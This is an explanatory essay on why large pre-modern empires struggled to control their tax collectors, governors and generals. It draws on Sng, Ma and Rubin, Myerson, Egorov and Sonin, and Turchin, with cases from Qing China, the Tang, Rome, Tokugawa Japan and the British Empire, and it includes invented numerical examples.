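In Sng's model, the ruler sets an official tax rate τ, which is a share of income. The collector can demand a surcharge ε on top and keep it. He demands it only from peasants, because the local elite have connections at court and would complain. If N peasants earn Y(N) between them, the surcharge brings him ε·Y(N). The ruler catches him with probability q(ε), which rises ever more steeply as the surcharge grows, and the punishment costs him U. The collector therefore chooses ε to maximise

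ε·Y(N) − q(ε)·U

He raises the surcharge until a little more of it would add as much to his expected punishment as to his takings:

Y(N) = q′(ε)·U

Here q′(ε) is the rate at which the risk of detection rises with the surcharge. When the ruler has poor information, this rate is low, so the collector can raise the surcharge further before the risk outweighs the gain.

The ruler would like τ to be as high as possible, but peasants revolt if τ + ε exceeds some limit r. The collectors disregard this limit, since each keeps the whole of his own surcharge and the ruler bears most of the cost of a revolt. The ruler has to leave room for the theft he cannot prevent, so the most he can charge is

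τ = r − ε

Weaker monitoring thus raises the surcharge and lowers the official tax by the same amount. The peasants pay r in total either way, so they can be heavily burdened even when the official tax is low. An extra tax office also brings in less when the official rate is low, so the ruler opens fewer of them and the state is smaller.

In an invented example, the peasants of a district earn 1,000 sacks of grain a year and revolt if they lose more than 35 percent of it. A collector who is caught adding a surcharge loses 500 sacks. Near the capital, the probability of detection is q = 10ε², where ε is the surcharge as a share of the harvest, so a surcharge of 10 percent carries a 10 percent risk of detection. The collector takes 100 sacks and expects to lose 50 in punishment, for an expected gain of 50. A surcharge of 5 or 15 percent would bring him an expected gain of only 37.5, so he chooses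 10. The ruler can then set an official tax of up to 25 percent without causing a revolt, which brings in 250 sacks.

In a distant district the ruler is half as likely to detect any given surcharge, so q = 5ε². The collector's best surcharge is now 20 percent, and the ruler can take only 15 percent, or 150 sacks. If a tax office costs 200 sacks a year to run, the ruler will open one in the near district but not in the distant one.

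### Why growth can reduce revenue

Suppose the population grows and peasant income grows with it, while the punishment and the quality of monitoring stay the same.

| Peasant income | Surcharge, near | Official tax, near | Revenue, near | Surcharge, far | Official tax, far | Revenue, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 30% | 150 | 10% | 25% | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 25% | 250 | 20% | 15% | 150 |
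| 1,500 | 15% | 20% | 300 | 30% | 5% | 75 |

Each percentage point of surcharge is worth more in a richer district but no riskier, so the collector takes a larger share. The ruler gets a shrinking share of a growing income. If q = kε², the surcharge is Y/(2kU) and the ruler's revenue is

rY − Y²/(2kU)

which peaks when Y = r·k·U. In the example, revenue peaks at an income of 1,750 sacks near the capital and at 875 in the distant district. Past that point, the ruler gets poorer as his subjects produce more.

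This result depends on the punishment, U, staying fixed. If U rose in step with the district's income, the surcharge would stay at the same percentage and revenue would grow with the economy. Sng argues that the emperor could not punish harder because his poor information meant he would sometimes punish honest men, and if penalties were severe, honest men would refuse to serve. Population growth also gave each official more work, which made the post less attractive, so the ruler had to become more lenient as corruption got worse. Of more than 400 officials whom the Qing impeached for corruption between 1736 and 1795, very few faced prosecution.

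The ruler could also pay collectors more, so that they had more to lose. Sng gives an example in which a collector can extort $1,000 but would then have a 20 percent chance of losing both that money and his wage. To keep him honest, the wage must exceed $4,000, because an 80 percent chance of $5,000 is worth $4,000. Since that wage is far more than the $1,000 he could extort, the ruler would do better to tolerate the theft.

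### Distance from Beijing and the decline in revenue

Kiser and Tong's 1992 work on Ming and Qing taxation is the only earlier study Sng reviews that explicitly linked agency costs to the empire's size. Sng tested the link with data on Chinese prefectures around 1820, measuring each one's distance from Beijing mostly along the imperial post roads. Among prefectures with similar population density, those farther from Beijing had lower land taxes per head and fewer counties per square kilometre. Both results were significant at the 1 percent level. The county result held when he excluded the prefectures more than 2,000 km away, about a third of the total. In the version published in 2014, Sng also reports that the state taxed and administered sparingly, especially far from Beijing.

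The Qing are unlikely to have inherited this pattern from earlier dynasties. When Sng replaced distance from Beijing with distance from Kaifeng and from Nanjing, two former capitals, the effect on county density became negligible or statistically insignificant. However, Beijing was also close to the northern frontier, where the court may have wanted more officials for military reasons. The data also do not show how much magistrates in different places extorted, so the central step in the model, that magistrates stole more where the emperor could see less, remains an inference.

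Sng also reconstructed Qing tax revenue from 1650 to 1850, when the population grew from under 150 million to over 400 million. Adjusted for inflation, revenue peaked early in the eighteenth century and then fell while the economy was still expanding. It would have fed and clothed 9.6 percent of the population in 1685, 5.4 percent in 1753 and 2.3 percent in 1848. The decline began long before the Opium War and the great rebellions, so they cannot have started it.

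The fall in revenue fits the model, but inflation may be a simpler explanation. The Qing fixed the land tax as a sum of silver per plot and hardly ever changed it, so rising prices would have eroded it even if every magistrate had been honest. Sng replies that the court had reason to fear raising the tax. When the Yongzheng emperor encouraged officials to report newly farmed land, they invented fields, and peasants had to pay tax on them. The court gave up the policy. In the early nineteenth century, when falling prices made the fixed sums heavier, the court repeatedly waived or postponed part of the tax, including about 14 percent of it in 1812.

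Even so, geography cannot explain why the Qing taxed more lightly than their predecessors, because distances within China proper had not changed much. Before 1600 the Ming collected about 10 percent of farm output through land taxes and labour levies. According to *Fiscal Policy and Institutions in Imperial China*, the Qing probably had the smallest state relative to its economy of any dynasty after the Qin. Either economic growth or a change of policy must account for the difference.

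The number of officials is weaker evidence. China had one civilian official per 11,250 people in 1750, whereas England already had one royal official per 4,000 in the sixteenth century. But Russia, which was larger than China, had one per 10,000. Sng also calls these comparisons anecdotal.

### What the magistrates took

In the best-known estimate of extortion, the historian Chang Chung-li calculated that a typical magistrate in the early nineteenth century made 30,000 taels a year beyond his official income. For 1,500 magistrates that comes to 45 million taels, more than the roughly 40 million that reached the treasury each year in the 1840s. Ni and Van estimate that corruption amounted to more than a fifth of China's agricultural output in the mid-nineteenth century.

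These estimates are hard to reconcile. Sng and Moriguchi (2014) calculate in *Asia's little divergence* that Qing revenue on the eve of the Opium War was at most 2 percent of national income. Extortion of 45 million taels would then be a little over 2 percent of national income. Higher officials and clerks took money too, but they would have had to take several times as much as all the magistrates together to reach Ni and Van's figure.

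Sng and Moriguchi compare China with the domain of the Tokugawa shogun, the foremost of Japan's lords, who directly ruled about 15 percent of the country's farmland. Two common explanations of low Chinese taxes are that China did not fight wars with rival states on the European scale and that its government professed the Confucian ideal of light, benevolent rule. Both should apply to Japan as well, because it fought no wars on that scale either and its government professed the same ideal. The main difference Sng and Moriguchi point to is size. China proper was almost 90 times as large as the shogun's domain.

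The shogun and the Chinese emperors used similar methods to watch their magistrates, but the methods worked better for the shogun, who governed on a smaller scale. From 1720 the shogun put petition boxes in major cities so that people could report abuses, and his officials investigated every petition. The Qianlong and Jiaqing emperors also invited petitions, but received so many that they soon reversed the policy. Some complainants killed themselves outside the palace gates to get the emperor's attention.

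The shogun collected more than 15 percent of national income in his domain. His revenue rose with the population until the early eighteenth century, when both levelled off, while China's revenue fell as its population grew. One magistrate in the 1790s estimated that bribes and entertainment for officials cost Japanese villages about 1 percent of their harvest. In one of the worst cases the shogun's government prosecuted, the figure was about 13 percent.

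The comparison also roughly tests the theory. Sng and Moriguchi assume that peasants in both countries would bear the same total burden before revolting. In Japan, taxes and ordinary bribes took at least 16 percent of income. If Chang's figure is right, taxes and magistrates' extortion in China took only about 4 percent, so the emperor could have taxed much more without provoking a revolt. If Ni and Van are right, the Chinese burden was at least as heavy as the Japanese one, which fits the theory. Sng would add that the burden was uneven. Some gentry families paid no tax, while commoners could pay three or four times what they legally owed. But if the legal tax was very light, even commoners who paid four times as much may have paid less than the shogun's subjects.

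Japan's lords also had to support a large hereditary warrior class, which gave them a reason to tax heavily that had nothing to do with monitoring. Although the Qing taxed lightly, their total revenue was far larger than the shogun's. Sng and Moriguchi take the size of each state as given, and suggest that peace and risk-sharing between regions made a large China worthwhile despite its agency costs. Their evidence supports the claim that agency costs rose with size, but not the claim that these costs stopped China from growing.

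### A ruler who cannot promise not to confiscate

In Sng's account, the emperor would have taxed more if he could have watched his officials better. Other economists doubt that he wanted to tax more. In *Rock, Scissors, Paper*, Ma (2011) argues that a dynasty with no rival for power and a long future ahead cared more about surviving than about maximising revenue, and that low taxes helped it avoid revolt.

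Ma and Rubin (2017) go further in *The Paradox of Power*, arguing that weak administration could be an absolute ruler's best choice. Suppose the emperor pays his officials high salaries and records every payment. When war or famine comes, he needs money quickly and knows where to find it. No court or parliament can stop him from taking the salaries back, so his promise not to would be worthless. An official who sees a one-in-four chance of losing a recorded salary of 1,000 taels would value it at only 750, but he would value 1,000 taels that the emperor cannot find at the full amount.

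The emperor's solution is to pay low salaries, ask for little tax and let officials collect extra off the books. Because he has little capacity to find this hidden income, officials can count on keeping it, and in an emergency they are willing to collect more for him rather than lose such valuable posts. For an absolute ruler in this model, weaker monitoring leads to more revenue in a crisis, the opposite of Sng's result. Ma and Rubin elsewhere call the low investment in administration "a conscious choice".

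Qing emperors did seize money in emergencies. Suppressing the White Lotus rebellion of 1796–1804 cost nearly 150 million taels, about twice the treasury's reserves at their peak. To pay for wars, the court cut officials' salaries, forced the wealthy to contribute and sold government posts.

Both explanations can account for the Yongzheng emperor's reform of 1724, which legalised a surcharge, averaging about 12 percent of the regular tax, to fund local government. The reform had largely failed by the end of the century. Sng attributes this to uneven price rises, which gave magistrates legitimate reasons to collect more than the permitted rate and once again made extortion hard to identify. Ma and Rubin stress that higher officials began to divert the money once it appeared in the official accounts, so local officials went back to relying on unrecorded income.

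Tokugawa Japan supports Sng's explanation, because the shogun had no constitution to bind him either, yet he taxed his small domain heavily. Sng also better explains why taxes fell with distance from Beijing. In Ma and Rubin's model, an absolute ruler keeps official peacetime taxes as low as possible however well he can monitor his officials, so there is no obvious reason for those taxes to fall with distance. Emergencies would provide a more direct test. If distant provinces sent a larger share of their income than near ones when the dynasty was in danger, that would support Ma and Rubin, while a smaller share would support Sng. Another test would be how an absolute ruler responded to a cheap new way of monitoring officials. Sng's model implies that official taxes would rise, while Ma and Rubin's implies that the ruler might not adopt it.

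Ma and Rubin regard Sng's explanation of extortion as consistent with their own, and both may be correct. But if Ma and Rubin are right, the emperor would have had to give up some of his power to confiscate, as well as improve supervision, to strengthen the Qing state.

### Fixed quotas and tax farming

A ruler who cannot see what his collectors take can demand a fixed amount and check only whether it arrives. The Qing gave each county a quota based on its farmland and the quality of its soil. Beijing did not have to track every household's tax and could easily spot a shortfall. But revenue did not grow with the economy, and the magistrate could keep whatever he collected above the quota. He might add a tiny amount to every household's bill, or demand payment in copper coins at an exchange rate he set. In northern Jiangsu in the 1840s, poorly connected households paid 6,000 to 16,000 copper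 coins for each measure of rice they owed, while powerful ones paid the market price of 2,000 to 3,000.

The Japanese set quotas for villages instead. Village leaders divided the tax among households, and the whole village was liable for it. Officials rarely dealt with individual peasants, so they had fewer chances to extort from them. Under this system, villagers needed permission to travel or change residence. Ming China had tried a similar system, but its people could move to open frontiers. Each household that left increased the tax burden on those who stayed, which gave them more reason to leave too. By the seventeenth century, the government was taxing households instead of villages.

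Under tax farming, the ruler sells the right to collect taxes for a fixed sum, and the buyer keeps whatever he collects beyond that. In the distant district of the earlier example, peasants will tolerate a total burden of 350 sacks, of which the ruler receives 150. If several merchants who know the district compete for the right, one might offer 300 sacks, and the ruler would double his revenue without sending an inspector. But the ruler does not know what the district can yield, so merchants who agree not to compete can buy the right cheaply. A tax farmer who holds the right for only one year also has no reason to stop at 35 percent, because the ruler will have to deal with any revolt. A longer lease gives the tax farmer a reason to protect the district's income, but also time to become powerful there.

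Rulers who used tax farmers therefore still had to do some monitoring. Ma and Rubin cite research on the Ottoman Empire, where the sultan used judges to watch tax farmers. They also note that rulers could rarely tell how much their tax farmers collected, much as the Qing could not tell what their magistrates took. Some Chinese gentry became tax farmers without being appointed. They paid taxes on behalf of peasants, at the low rates that officials charged well-connected families, and took a fee.

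After the Taiping rebellion broke out in 1850, the Qing extended fixed payments to whole provinces. Each provincial government sent Beijing a set amount of silver a year and kept the rest, so governors had a reason to stop their subordinates from stealing. In provinces the rebellion had affected, governors reduced what peasants actually paid without reducing the state's income. In exchange, the court had to give governors powers it had previously kept for itself, and it never fully recovered them.

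## Governors and generals who could rebel

Besides keeping more of the taxes, provincial governors after 1850 raised and paid their own armies, because the Qing dynasty's regular troops could not defeat the Taiping rebels. An official needs soldiers to hold a distant province, but if he has enough to defend it, he may have enough to keep it for himself. If the ruler gives him too few to rebel, a neighbour or a local uprising may take the province. Political scientists call this choice between a capable agent and a controllable one the governor's dilemma.

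A ruler can also provoke the revolt he fears by removing a governor. *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* recounts that Julius Caesar marched his army on Rome after the Senate removed him as governor of Gaul and so ended his immunity from prosecution. If he had obeyed, he would have faced trial without an army to protect him.

### What loyalty must be worth

Suppose a governor thinks that ruling his province as an independent king would be worth K to him, and that a revolt would succeed with probability p. A failed revolt means death, which counts as zero. Let W be the present value of everything he expects to receive if he stays loyal. He stays loyal if

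W ≥ p·K

In an invented example, independence is worth 10,000 sacks of grain to a governor, and a revolt has a 40 percent chance of success. Loyalty then has to be worth at least 4,000 sacks to him. Near the capital, where the ruler's troops arrive quickly, the chance might be only 10 percent, and 1,000 sacks would be enough.

Myerson (2015), in *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy*, combines this problem with hidden corruption. The ruler cannot see whether his governor is honest. He sees only the crises in the province, such as riots and raids, which happen more often under a corrupt governor but sometimes happen under an honest one. Myerson's lecture *Fundamental theory of institutions* works out how much each crisis has to cost the governor. If corruption brings him γ a year, and crises come at a yearly rate of α when he is honest and β when he is not, the penalty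 must be

τ = γ / (β − α)

Suppose corruption gains a governor 100 sacks a year and raises the rate of crises from one to three per decade. The penalty for a crisis is then 100 / 0.2 = 500 sacks. A year of corruption adds 0.2 × 500 = 100 sacks to the penalties he expects, which cancels his gain.

The penalty must not make revolt attractive. If the governor's prospects are worth exactly 4,000 sacks and a crisis takes away 500, he will rebel. The ruler therefore has to owe him at least p·K + τ, or 4,500 sacks, before any crisis occurs. He can do this only if the governor believes that he will pay. Let H be the largest debt that governors trust the ruler to honour. The whole arrangement works only if

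H ≥ p·K + τ

Myerson's model does not include geography, but the example shows how the condition could limit an empire's size. If governors trust the ruler to pay up to 4,000 sacks, he can hold the near province, which requires a promise of 1,500, but not the distant one, which requires 4,500. Promising more would not help, because the governors would not believe him.

Even a trusted ruler has to punish carefully. The governor learns of a crisis before the ruler does, and if he knew it meant dismissal, he would revolt at once. In Myerson's solution, the ruler calls him to court, where he cannot rebel, and decides his fate partly by chance. A governor with a credit of 4,500 sacks would have eight chances in nine of returning to his post on the same terms, and would otherwise lose everything. On average this is worth 4,000 sacks, just enough to bring him to the trial. Because the ruler gains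 by dismissing him and selling the vacant post, other high officials have to watch the trial to keep it fair.

The ruler spends least by postponing the governor's reward. He makes promises until the debt reaches H, and only then starts paying him. If H is 6,000 sacks and each year of delay reduces the value of income by 5 percent, the ruler eventually pays 350 sacks a year between crises, from a province that yields 1,000. Over time the governors become an entrenched aristocracy with large claims on the ruler. Myerson (2024) adds in *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* that officials also value good posts for their children, so a ruler can save money by promising those too, which tends to make the elite hereditary.

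### Why an absolute ruler is hard to believe

Most of this depends on H, and nobody can take an emperor to court. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, studies the same problem among the captains who fight to put a leader in power. In his numerical example, the ruler's revenue is 90 a year and a challenger appears every five years on average. Each of the 30 captains must receive 2.5 a year to make fighting worth the risk, so together they take 75, or 83 percent of the revenue.

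Once he has won, the leader has a reason to cheat his captains. If he pays them what he owes, he keeps 15 a year and wins half his future battles, which makes his position worth 100 in present value. If he pays them nothing, he keeps all 90 until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 360. Captains who foresee this will not fight for him.

The leader can solve the problem by gathering his captains in a court where each can see how he treats the others, provided the court can depose him at once. He then gains nothing by cheating, so he prefers to pay. In this example, the court's refusal to support him in the next battle would not be enough, because he would still have the 360. Myerson concludes that a ruler whose supporters can remove him usually has a better chance of winning power than one who answers to nobody. Ma and Rubin's account of Qing officials, who preferred income the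 emperor could not find, depends on the same weakness of absolute power.

The court protects only people whose complaints it hears and cares about. A general from outside the ruling families, posted a month's ride away, may have few friends at court.

### Loyal ministers and able ones

A ruler who cannot make loyalty more rewarding than betrayal may instead look for people who are unlikely to betray him. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains why such people are often not very good at their jobs. A vizier, or chief minister, has to judge which of the ruler's enemies are dangerous, and the same skill lets him judge which plots are worth joining.

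In an invented example, plotters ask a minister to join them. Half of all plots would succeed with his help. He would gain 100 sacks from a successful plot and lose 150 from a failed one. A minister who cannot tell which plots will succeed would lose 25 sacks on average by joining, so he refuses. An able minister can tell, so he joins only the plots that will succeed, gaining 100 sacks each time, and the ruler loses him when he is needed.

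Harsher punishment does not solve this, because a ruler can punish a traitor only if the ruler survives the plot. According to Egorov and Sonin, weak and insecure dictators are the most likely to give up competence for loyalty, which presumably weakens them further. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called their work a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise estimates. On his blog, the political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits it as the first model of the trade-off. He also previews a newer model, written with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, that is closer to a frontier general's position because the agent can try to replace the ruler.

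### An Lushan's revolt

In the 740s the Tang dynasty of China kept about 490,000 soldiers on its frontiers under ten regional commands. The troops were mostly long-service professionals, and their generals also controlled local supplies and revenue. Few good troops remained near the capital, Chang'an.

The chief minister, Li Linfu, favoured generals of non-Chinese origin for these commands. Aristocratic generals could return to court after a victory and compete for his post, but men from the frontier had no connections there and seemed unable to use their success in politics. His choice resembles that of Egorov and Sonin's dictator, except that Li did not sacrifice military ability.

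One general in a position to rebel was An Lushan, who was of Sogdian and Turkic descent. He took over the command at Fanyang, near modern Beijing, in 744, and by 751 he held two neighbouring commands as well. The three commands had more than 180,000 soldiers, over a third of the frontier army. He stayed at Fanyang for eleven years, long enough to choose his own officers and win their loyalty.

An's position depended on the favour of the Xuanzong emperor, who was about seventy, and the heir to the throne disliked An. After Li Linfu died, the new chief minister, Yang Guozhong, repeatedly told the emperor that An was about to rebel. An came to court in 754 and kept his commands. In 755 Yang's men raided An's house in the capital and killed some of his associates, and An ignored later summonses. In terms of Myerson's condition, An's reward for loyalty was now limited to what an old emperor could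 guarantee against his minister and his heir, and An no longer seemed likely to get a fair trial at court.

An revolted in December 755, claiming to have secret orders to remove Yang. His army took Luoyang, the second capital, about a month later. The emperor executed two of his own generals for retreating and ordered a third, against his advice, to leave a strong defensive position and attack. The rebels destroyed his army, and the emperor fled Chang'an. An's son murdered An in 757, but the war lasted until 763.

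The surviving accounts rest largely on records of the dynasty that An attacked, and they portray him as planning treason for years. If they are right, Yang's hostility determined only the timing of the rebellion. The size of An's army would matter whether or not they are right, since a general with a tenth as many troops could hardly have marched on the capital.

To end the war, the court let several rebel generals remain as governors in the north-east. They kept the taxes they collected, appointed their own officials and often passed their posts to their sons. Between 755 and 764 the number of households on the tax registers fell from about 9 million to 3 million, mostly because officials could no longer count them. The Tang still ruled until 907, though with less territory under direct control.

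### Rome's third-century crisis

Rome had more than twenty emperors between 235 and 284, and most died violently. Many were generals whose soldiers had proclaimed them emperor. In 253 Aemilian, the governor of Moesia on the lower Danube, defeated an army of Goths. His soldiers declared him emperor, and he marched into Italy. The troops of the reigning emperor, Gallus, killed Gallus rather than fight Aemilian. Another general, Valerian, had been bringing soldiers from the Rhine to help Gallus. Those soldiers proclaimed Valerian emperor, and Aemilian's own men killed Aemilian after he had reigned for about three months.

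Soldiers had good reasons to proclaim their general emperor. A new emperor customarily gave them a large bonus, and an emperor on their own frontier would pay attention to its defence. The general might have had little choice. Once his soldiers had hailed him as emperor, the existing emperor would treat him as a traitor whether or not he had wanted the throne, so he had nothing to gain by staying loyal.

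Each civil war also drew troops away from the frontiers, which encouraged raids, and the raids gave the armies more reason to want an emperor nearby. After the Persians captured Valerian in 260, Postumus, a commander on the Rhine, set up a separate empire in Gaul, Britain and Spain. In the east, the ruler of the Syrian city of Palmyra fought off the Persians for Rome, and after his death his widow Zenobia took Egypt. The emperor Aurelian recovered both regions by 274.

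Foreign threats were part of the problem, along with disloyal generals. A more aggressive dynasty had come to power in Persia in the 220s, and larger Germanic confederations had formed beyond the Rhine and Danube. The emperors now had to fight on several frontiers at once, so they had to give large armies to other men. An empire with one threatened frontier could have kept its ruler and main army in the same place.

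The emperor Diocletian (reigned 284–305) responded by appointing a co-emperor and later two junior emperors, so that each main frontier had a ruler close by. He also roughly doubled the number of provinces, to about a hundred, and in many of them put a general in charge of the soldiers and a civil governor in charge of the taxes. His successor Constantine carried this separation further, and by then a general who wanted to revolt needed a civilian's help to feed his men.

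The reform added officials at every level, including a new layer between the provinces and the emperors. Lactantius, a Christian writer who hated Diocletian, complained that people who received money from the state had begun to outnumber those who paid taxes. He was surely exaggerating. Revolts became less frequent but did not stop. The co-emperors shared power only as long as they cooperated, and they were soon fighting each other.

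### What the remedies cost

Rotating governors reminds the people of a province that they owe obedience to the ruler, not to the current governor. But as Myerson points out, a governor who will soon leave has no reason to care about the province's long-term development. Empires therefore also needed local landowners who stayed, protected investments and could complain to the ruler about a governor.

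Short terms can also cost money, because a governor with only a few years to get rich has to steal faster. Cicero, who prosecuted Gaius Verres for plundering Sicily in the 70s BC, alleged that Verres had divided the profits of three years in office among himself, his defenders and the jurors who would try him.

When An Lushan revolted, the court executed his son, who was living in Chang'an. Holding a governor's family hostage gives him more to lose by rebelling, but it cannot stop him if he already expects to lose everything. The Tokugawa shoguns of Japan used hostages more systematically, requiring lords to spend alternate periods in Edo, now Tokyo, and to leave their wives and heirs there permanently. The Edo households and the processions to and from the city took up a large part of the lords' revenue, which left less for soldiers but also less for other uses in their domains.

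The founder of the Song dynasty was a general who seized the throne in 960. The dynasty took command away from powerful generals, rotated troops and put civilians in charge of military policy, and no general overthrew it. Its armies were large and expensive, yet it lost north China to invaders in the 1120s. Many historians blame divided command and officers who did not know their men, though the Song also faced unusually strong enemies.

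Eunuchs could not found dynasties of their own, so emperors often trusted them with troops. A mutiny drove the Tang emperor Dezong from Chang'an in 783, and he later put eunuchs from his household in command of the palace army to protect himself against distant generals. During the ninth century, eunuch commanders used this army to choose emperors, and in 835 they killed the chief ministers who had plotted against them.

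Inspectors could themselves become a threat once they had troops. In 188 the Han court, facing rebellions, turned some of its provincial inspectors into governors with armies. Within a few years, several of them were fighting one another for control of China.

According to Myerson, Spain supervised the governors of its American colonies through regional courts called audiencias, to which towns could appeal. The judges exercised power as a group and could watch one another. Governors and judges usually came from Spain, where their families still lived, while the landowners who ran the towns were usually born in America. Neither group could easily hold a colony without the other. This system took time and limited the governors' freedom to act. When the empire broke up, the new states largely followed the boundaries of the audiencias.

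A ruler may tolerate bad government in return for loyalty. In Myerson's *Local agency costs of political centralization* (2021), an autocrat may keep an official who diverts money from public services, as long as the official passes some of it upwards. Residents bear the loss, and the ruler notices only when they stop making investments he can tax.

### Indirect rule and repeated punishment

Under indirect rule, the emperor saves the cost of officials and garrisons, but the local king or chief keeps most of the revenue and usually his own soldiers. He also has the support of people who regard him as their legitimate ruler. Their support makes him more useful than an appointed governor, but also harder to replace if he rebels.

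*The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) models how a government keeps a local ruler obedient. In each period the government either leaves him to control disturbances or sends in its own forces. When a large disturbance occurs, the government cannot tell whether he was negligent or unlucky. If it never punished him, he would make no effort, so it has to intervene after some large disturbances, even if he did his best. These interventions hurt both sides.

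Permanent occupation is the threat that would frighten a local ruler most, but a government cannot credibly make it, because the occupation would be expensive and bring the government nothing. The government will bear the cost of a harsh intervention only if it expects cooperation to resume afterwards, and the harsher the intervention, the sooner cooperation must resume. Beyond a certain point, more violence therefore makes the punishment less severe overall, because the intervention has to end earlier. The government's best policy is to alternate between peace and temporary, costly attacks.

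The model fits the way Rome controlled client kingdoms along its borders, with subsidies and the threat of invasion. Padró i Miquel and Yared also quote the strategist Edward Luttwak on the Ottomans, who had too few soldiers to hunt down rebels and instead pressed village chiefs to hand them over, with an occasional massacre as a warning. The paper illustrates the theory with historical episodes but does not estimate its effects. Still, the theory explains why revolts and punitive expeditions could recur for generations in an empire that was working about as well as it could.

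### Patronage among British governors

The harm done by preferring friends to capable officials is easier to measure in the British Empire, which kept detailed personnel and financial records. Guo Xu's *The Costs of Patronage* (2018) combines records on colonial governors and public finance from 1854 to 1966. The Secretary of State for the Colonies, a minister in London, had wide discretion over appointments until a reform in 1930. Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister if they shared ancestors or a similar social and educational background, such as having attended the same elite school.

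Connected and unconnected governors might differ in ability, so Xu compared each governor with himself. This was possible because ministers in London changed often, and the same governor could be connected to one minister and unconnected to the next while his own talents stayed the same.

Before the 1930 reform, governors received posts with salaries about a tenth higher when they were connected to the minister. While connected, they also granted more tax exemptions, collected a few percent less revenue and invested less. The differences in salary and performance both disappeared after the reform. This suggests that favour weakened governors' incentives, since a governor whose friend in London would promote him anyway had less reason to annoy local taxpayers.

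A British governor had little prospect of making himself king. He usually had few troops, served for only a few years and depended on a navy that London controlled. Xu's estimates therefore measure the cost of favouritism in an empire where it gave almost no protection against revolt. For a Roman emperor, losing a few percent of a province's revenue would have mattered little if it secured a Rhine commander who would not march on Italy. The larger risk was that a loyal but less able commander would lose the province to invaders.

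## Group cohesion and dynastic cycles

Rulers use inspectors, high pay and hostages to control people who might gain by betraying them. Men who grew up together, fought side by side and expect to share the spoils may serve a ruler well without these controls. The Arab historian Ibn Khaldun argued that such a group founds an empire, and that the empire fails when the group loses its asabiyya, the mutual loyalty that lets it act collectively. If he was right, officials become disloyal mainly because their dynasty has grown old, and this could harm a small state as much as a large one.

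### Ibn Khaldun on why dynasties decline

Ibn Khaldun (1332–1406) was born in Tunis and served a series of North African courts. AramcoWorld (2006) attributes his frequent changes of master to a taste for intrigue and the instability of the dynasties he worked for. In the late 1370s he wrote the *Muqaddimah*, the introduction to a world history. According to EBSCO's *Ibn Khaldūn*, he treated the rise and decline of states as a natural process, whereas traditionalists blamed the troubles of the Islamic world on its neglect of its original ideals.

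Ibn Khaldun thought asabiyya, or group solidarity, was strongest among people of the desert and mountains. They have no walls, garrisons or police, so a herding family depends on its kinsmen for protection, and everyone learns to fight for the others. Townspeople leave their defence to a governor and his soldiers and lose the habit of fighting for one another. A poor tribe can therefore defeat a richer and more numerous people, especially if a religious cause stops its clans from quarrelling.

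Ruling then dissolves the cohesion that made the conquest possible. The conquerors settle in cities, and their children grow up with servants and guards. The ruler also has reason to break up the group. His kinsmen helped him win the throne and expect a share of its power and wealth, and they are best placed to replace him. He pushes them aside and relies on clients and mercenaries, who fight for pay. He now has a principal-agent problem that his grandfather largely avoided, and he needs more tax revenue to manage it.

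Ibn Khaldun thought a dynasty lasted about three generations of forty years each. He based the forty years partly on the story of the Israelites, who stayed in the desert long enough for the generation raised in slavery to die out. A dynasty's first generation keeps the toughness of desert life and shares its glory. The second lives in comfort under one man, but remembers how its parents lived. The third has forgotten desert life and cannot defend itself, so the dynasty relies on hired soldiers and survives only until someone attacks it.

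Morocco's history fits Ibn Khaldun's theory well. The Almoravids, Berbers from the Sahara, founded Marrakesh around 1070 and held it for about 77 years. The Almohads, Berbers from the Atlas mountains who followed a religious reformer, took the city in 1147 and held it for about 122 years, until the Marinids took it in 1269. But Ibn Khaldun knew this history when he formed his theory, so it cannot be used to test the theory. Girdner's *The Political Economy of Ibn Khaldun’s Philosophy of History in the Muqaddimah* notes that Ibn Khaldun wrote mostly about North Africa, Spain and the Middle East but meant his principles to apply more generally. The principles may apply less well where no tribes live close to rich cities.

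Ibn Khaldun also argues in the *Muqaddimah* that a dynasty has to spread its own people over the provinces to hold them, so its territory stops growing when it runs out of people. For example, a tribe with 50,000 fighting men could hold twenty provinces if each needed a garrison of 2,500. If half the men in the next generation were unwilling to serve, the tribe could hold only ten, and the ruler would have to hire outsiders to guard the rest. He accepts, however, that people long used to obeying a dynasty may go on doing so after its asabiyya has gone.

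### Turchin's model of cohesion

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, gave this theory a mathematical form in *Historical Dynamics* (2003). He replaced the desert with the frontier between very different peoples. On such a frontier, groups that cooperate badly lose their wars and their neighbours absorb them, so cohesion grows. In the interior of an empire, no enemy is nearby, and people compete with one another instead. An empire's interior grows as it expands, so expansion reduces the cohesion the empire depends on.

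Cheon and Poghosyan (2015), in *Spiral orbits and oscillations in historical evolution of empires*, restate Turchin's two equations. A is the state's area and S its cohesion, which lies between 0 and 1:

dA/dt = c·S·A·(1 − A/h) − a

dS/dt = r·(1 − A/(2b))·S·(1 − S)

The first equation gives the rate at which the state gains land. A more cohesive state gains land faster, but the gain shrinks towards zero as the area approaches a limit, h. The constant a is the land the state loses in every period, before any gains offset it. In the second equation, cohesion rises while the area is below 2b and falls when it is above 2b. The constants c and r set how quickly land and cohesion change, respectively.

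In an invented example, the limit is 100 provinces, cohesion starts to fall above 40, and the state loses 5 provinces a decade. Let c be 1 and r be 0.5 per decade. A state with 15 provinces and a cohesion of 0.5 gains 0.5 × 15 × 0.85, or 6.4 provinces, in the first decade and loses 5. Its cohesion rises by 0.5 × 0.625 × 0.25, or 0.08. Repeating the calculation for each decade gives the following history:

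| Year | Provinces | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 44 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 87 | 0.38 |
| 150 | 73 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 49 | below 0.01 |
| 250 | 24 | below 0.01 |
| 300 | 0 | – |

Cohesion starts to fall soon after year 50, when the state passes 40 provinces, but the state keeps growing for another half-century. It is largest around year 100, when cohesion has already halved, so its size is a poor guide to its health. After that, it loses more land than it gains. Cohesion can recover once the state shrinks below 40 provinces again, around year 220, but by then cohesion is so close to zero that the state disappears first.

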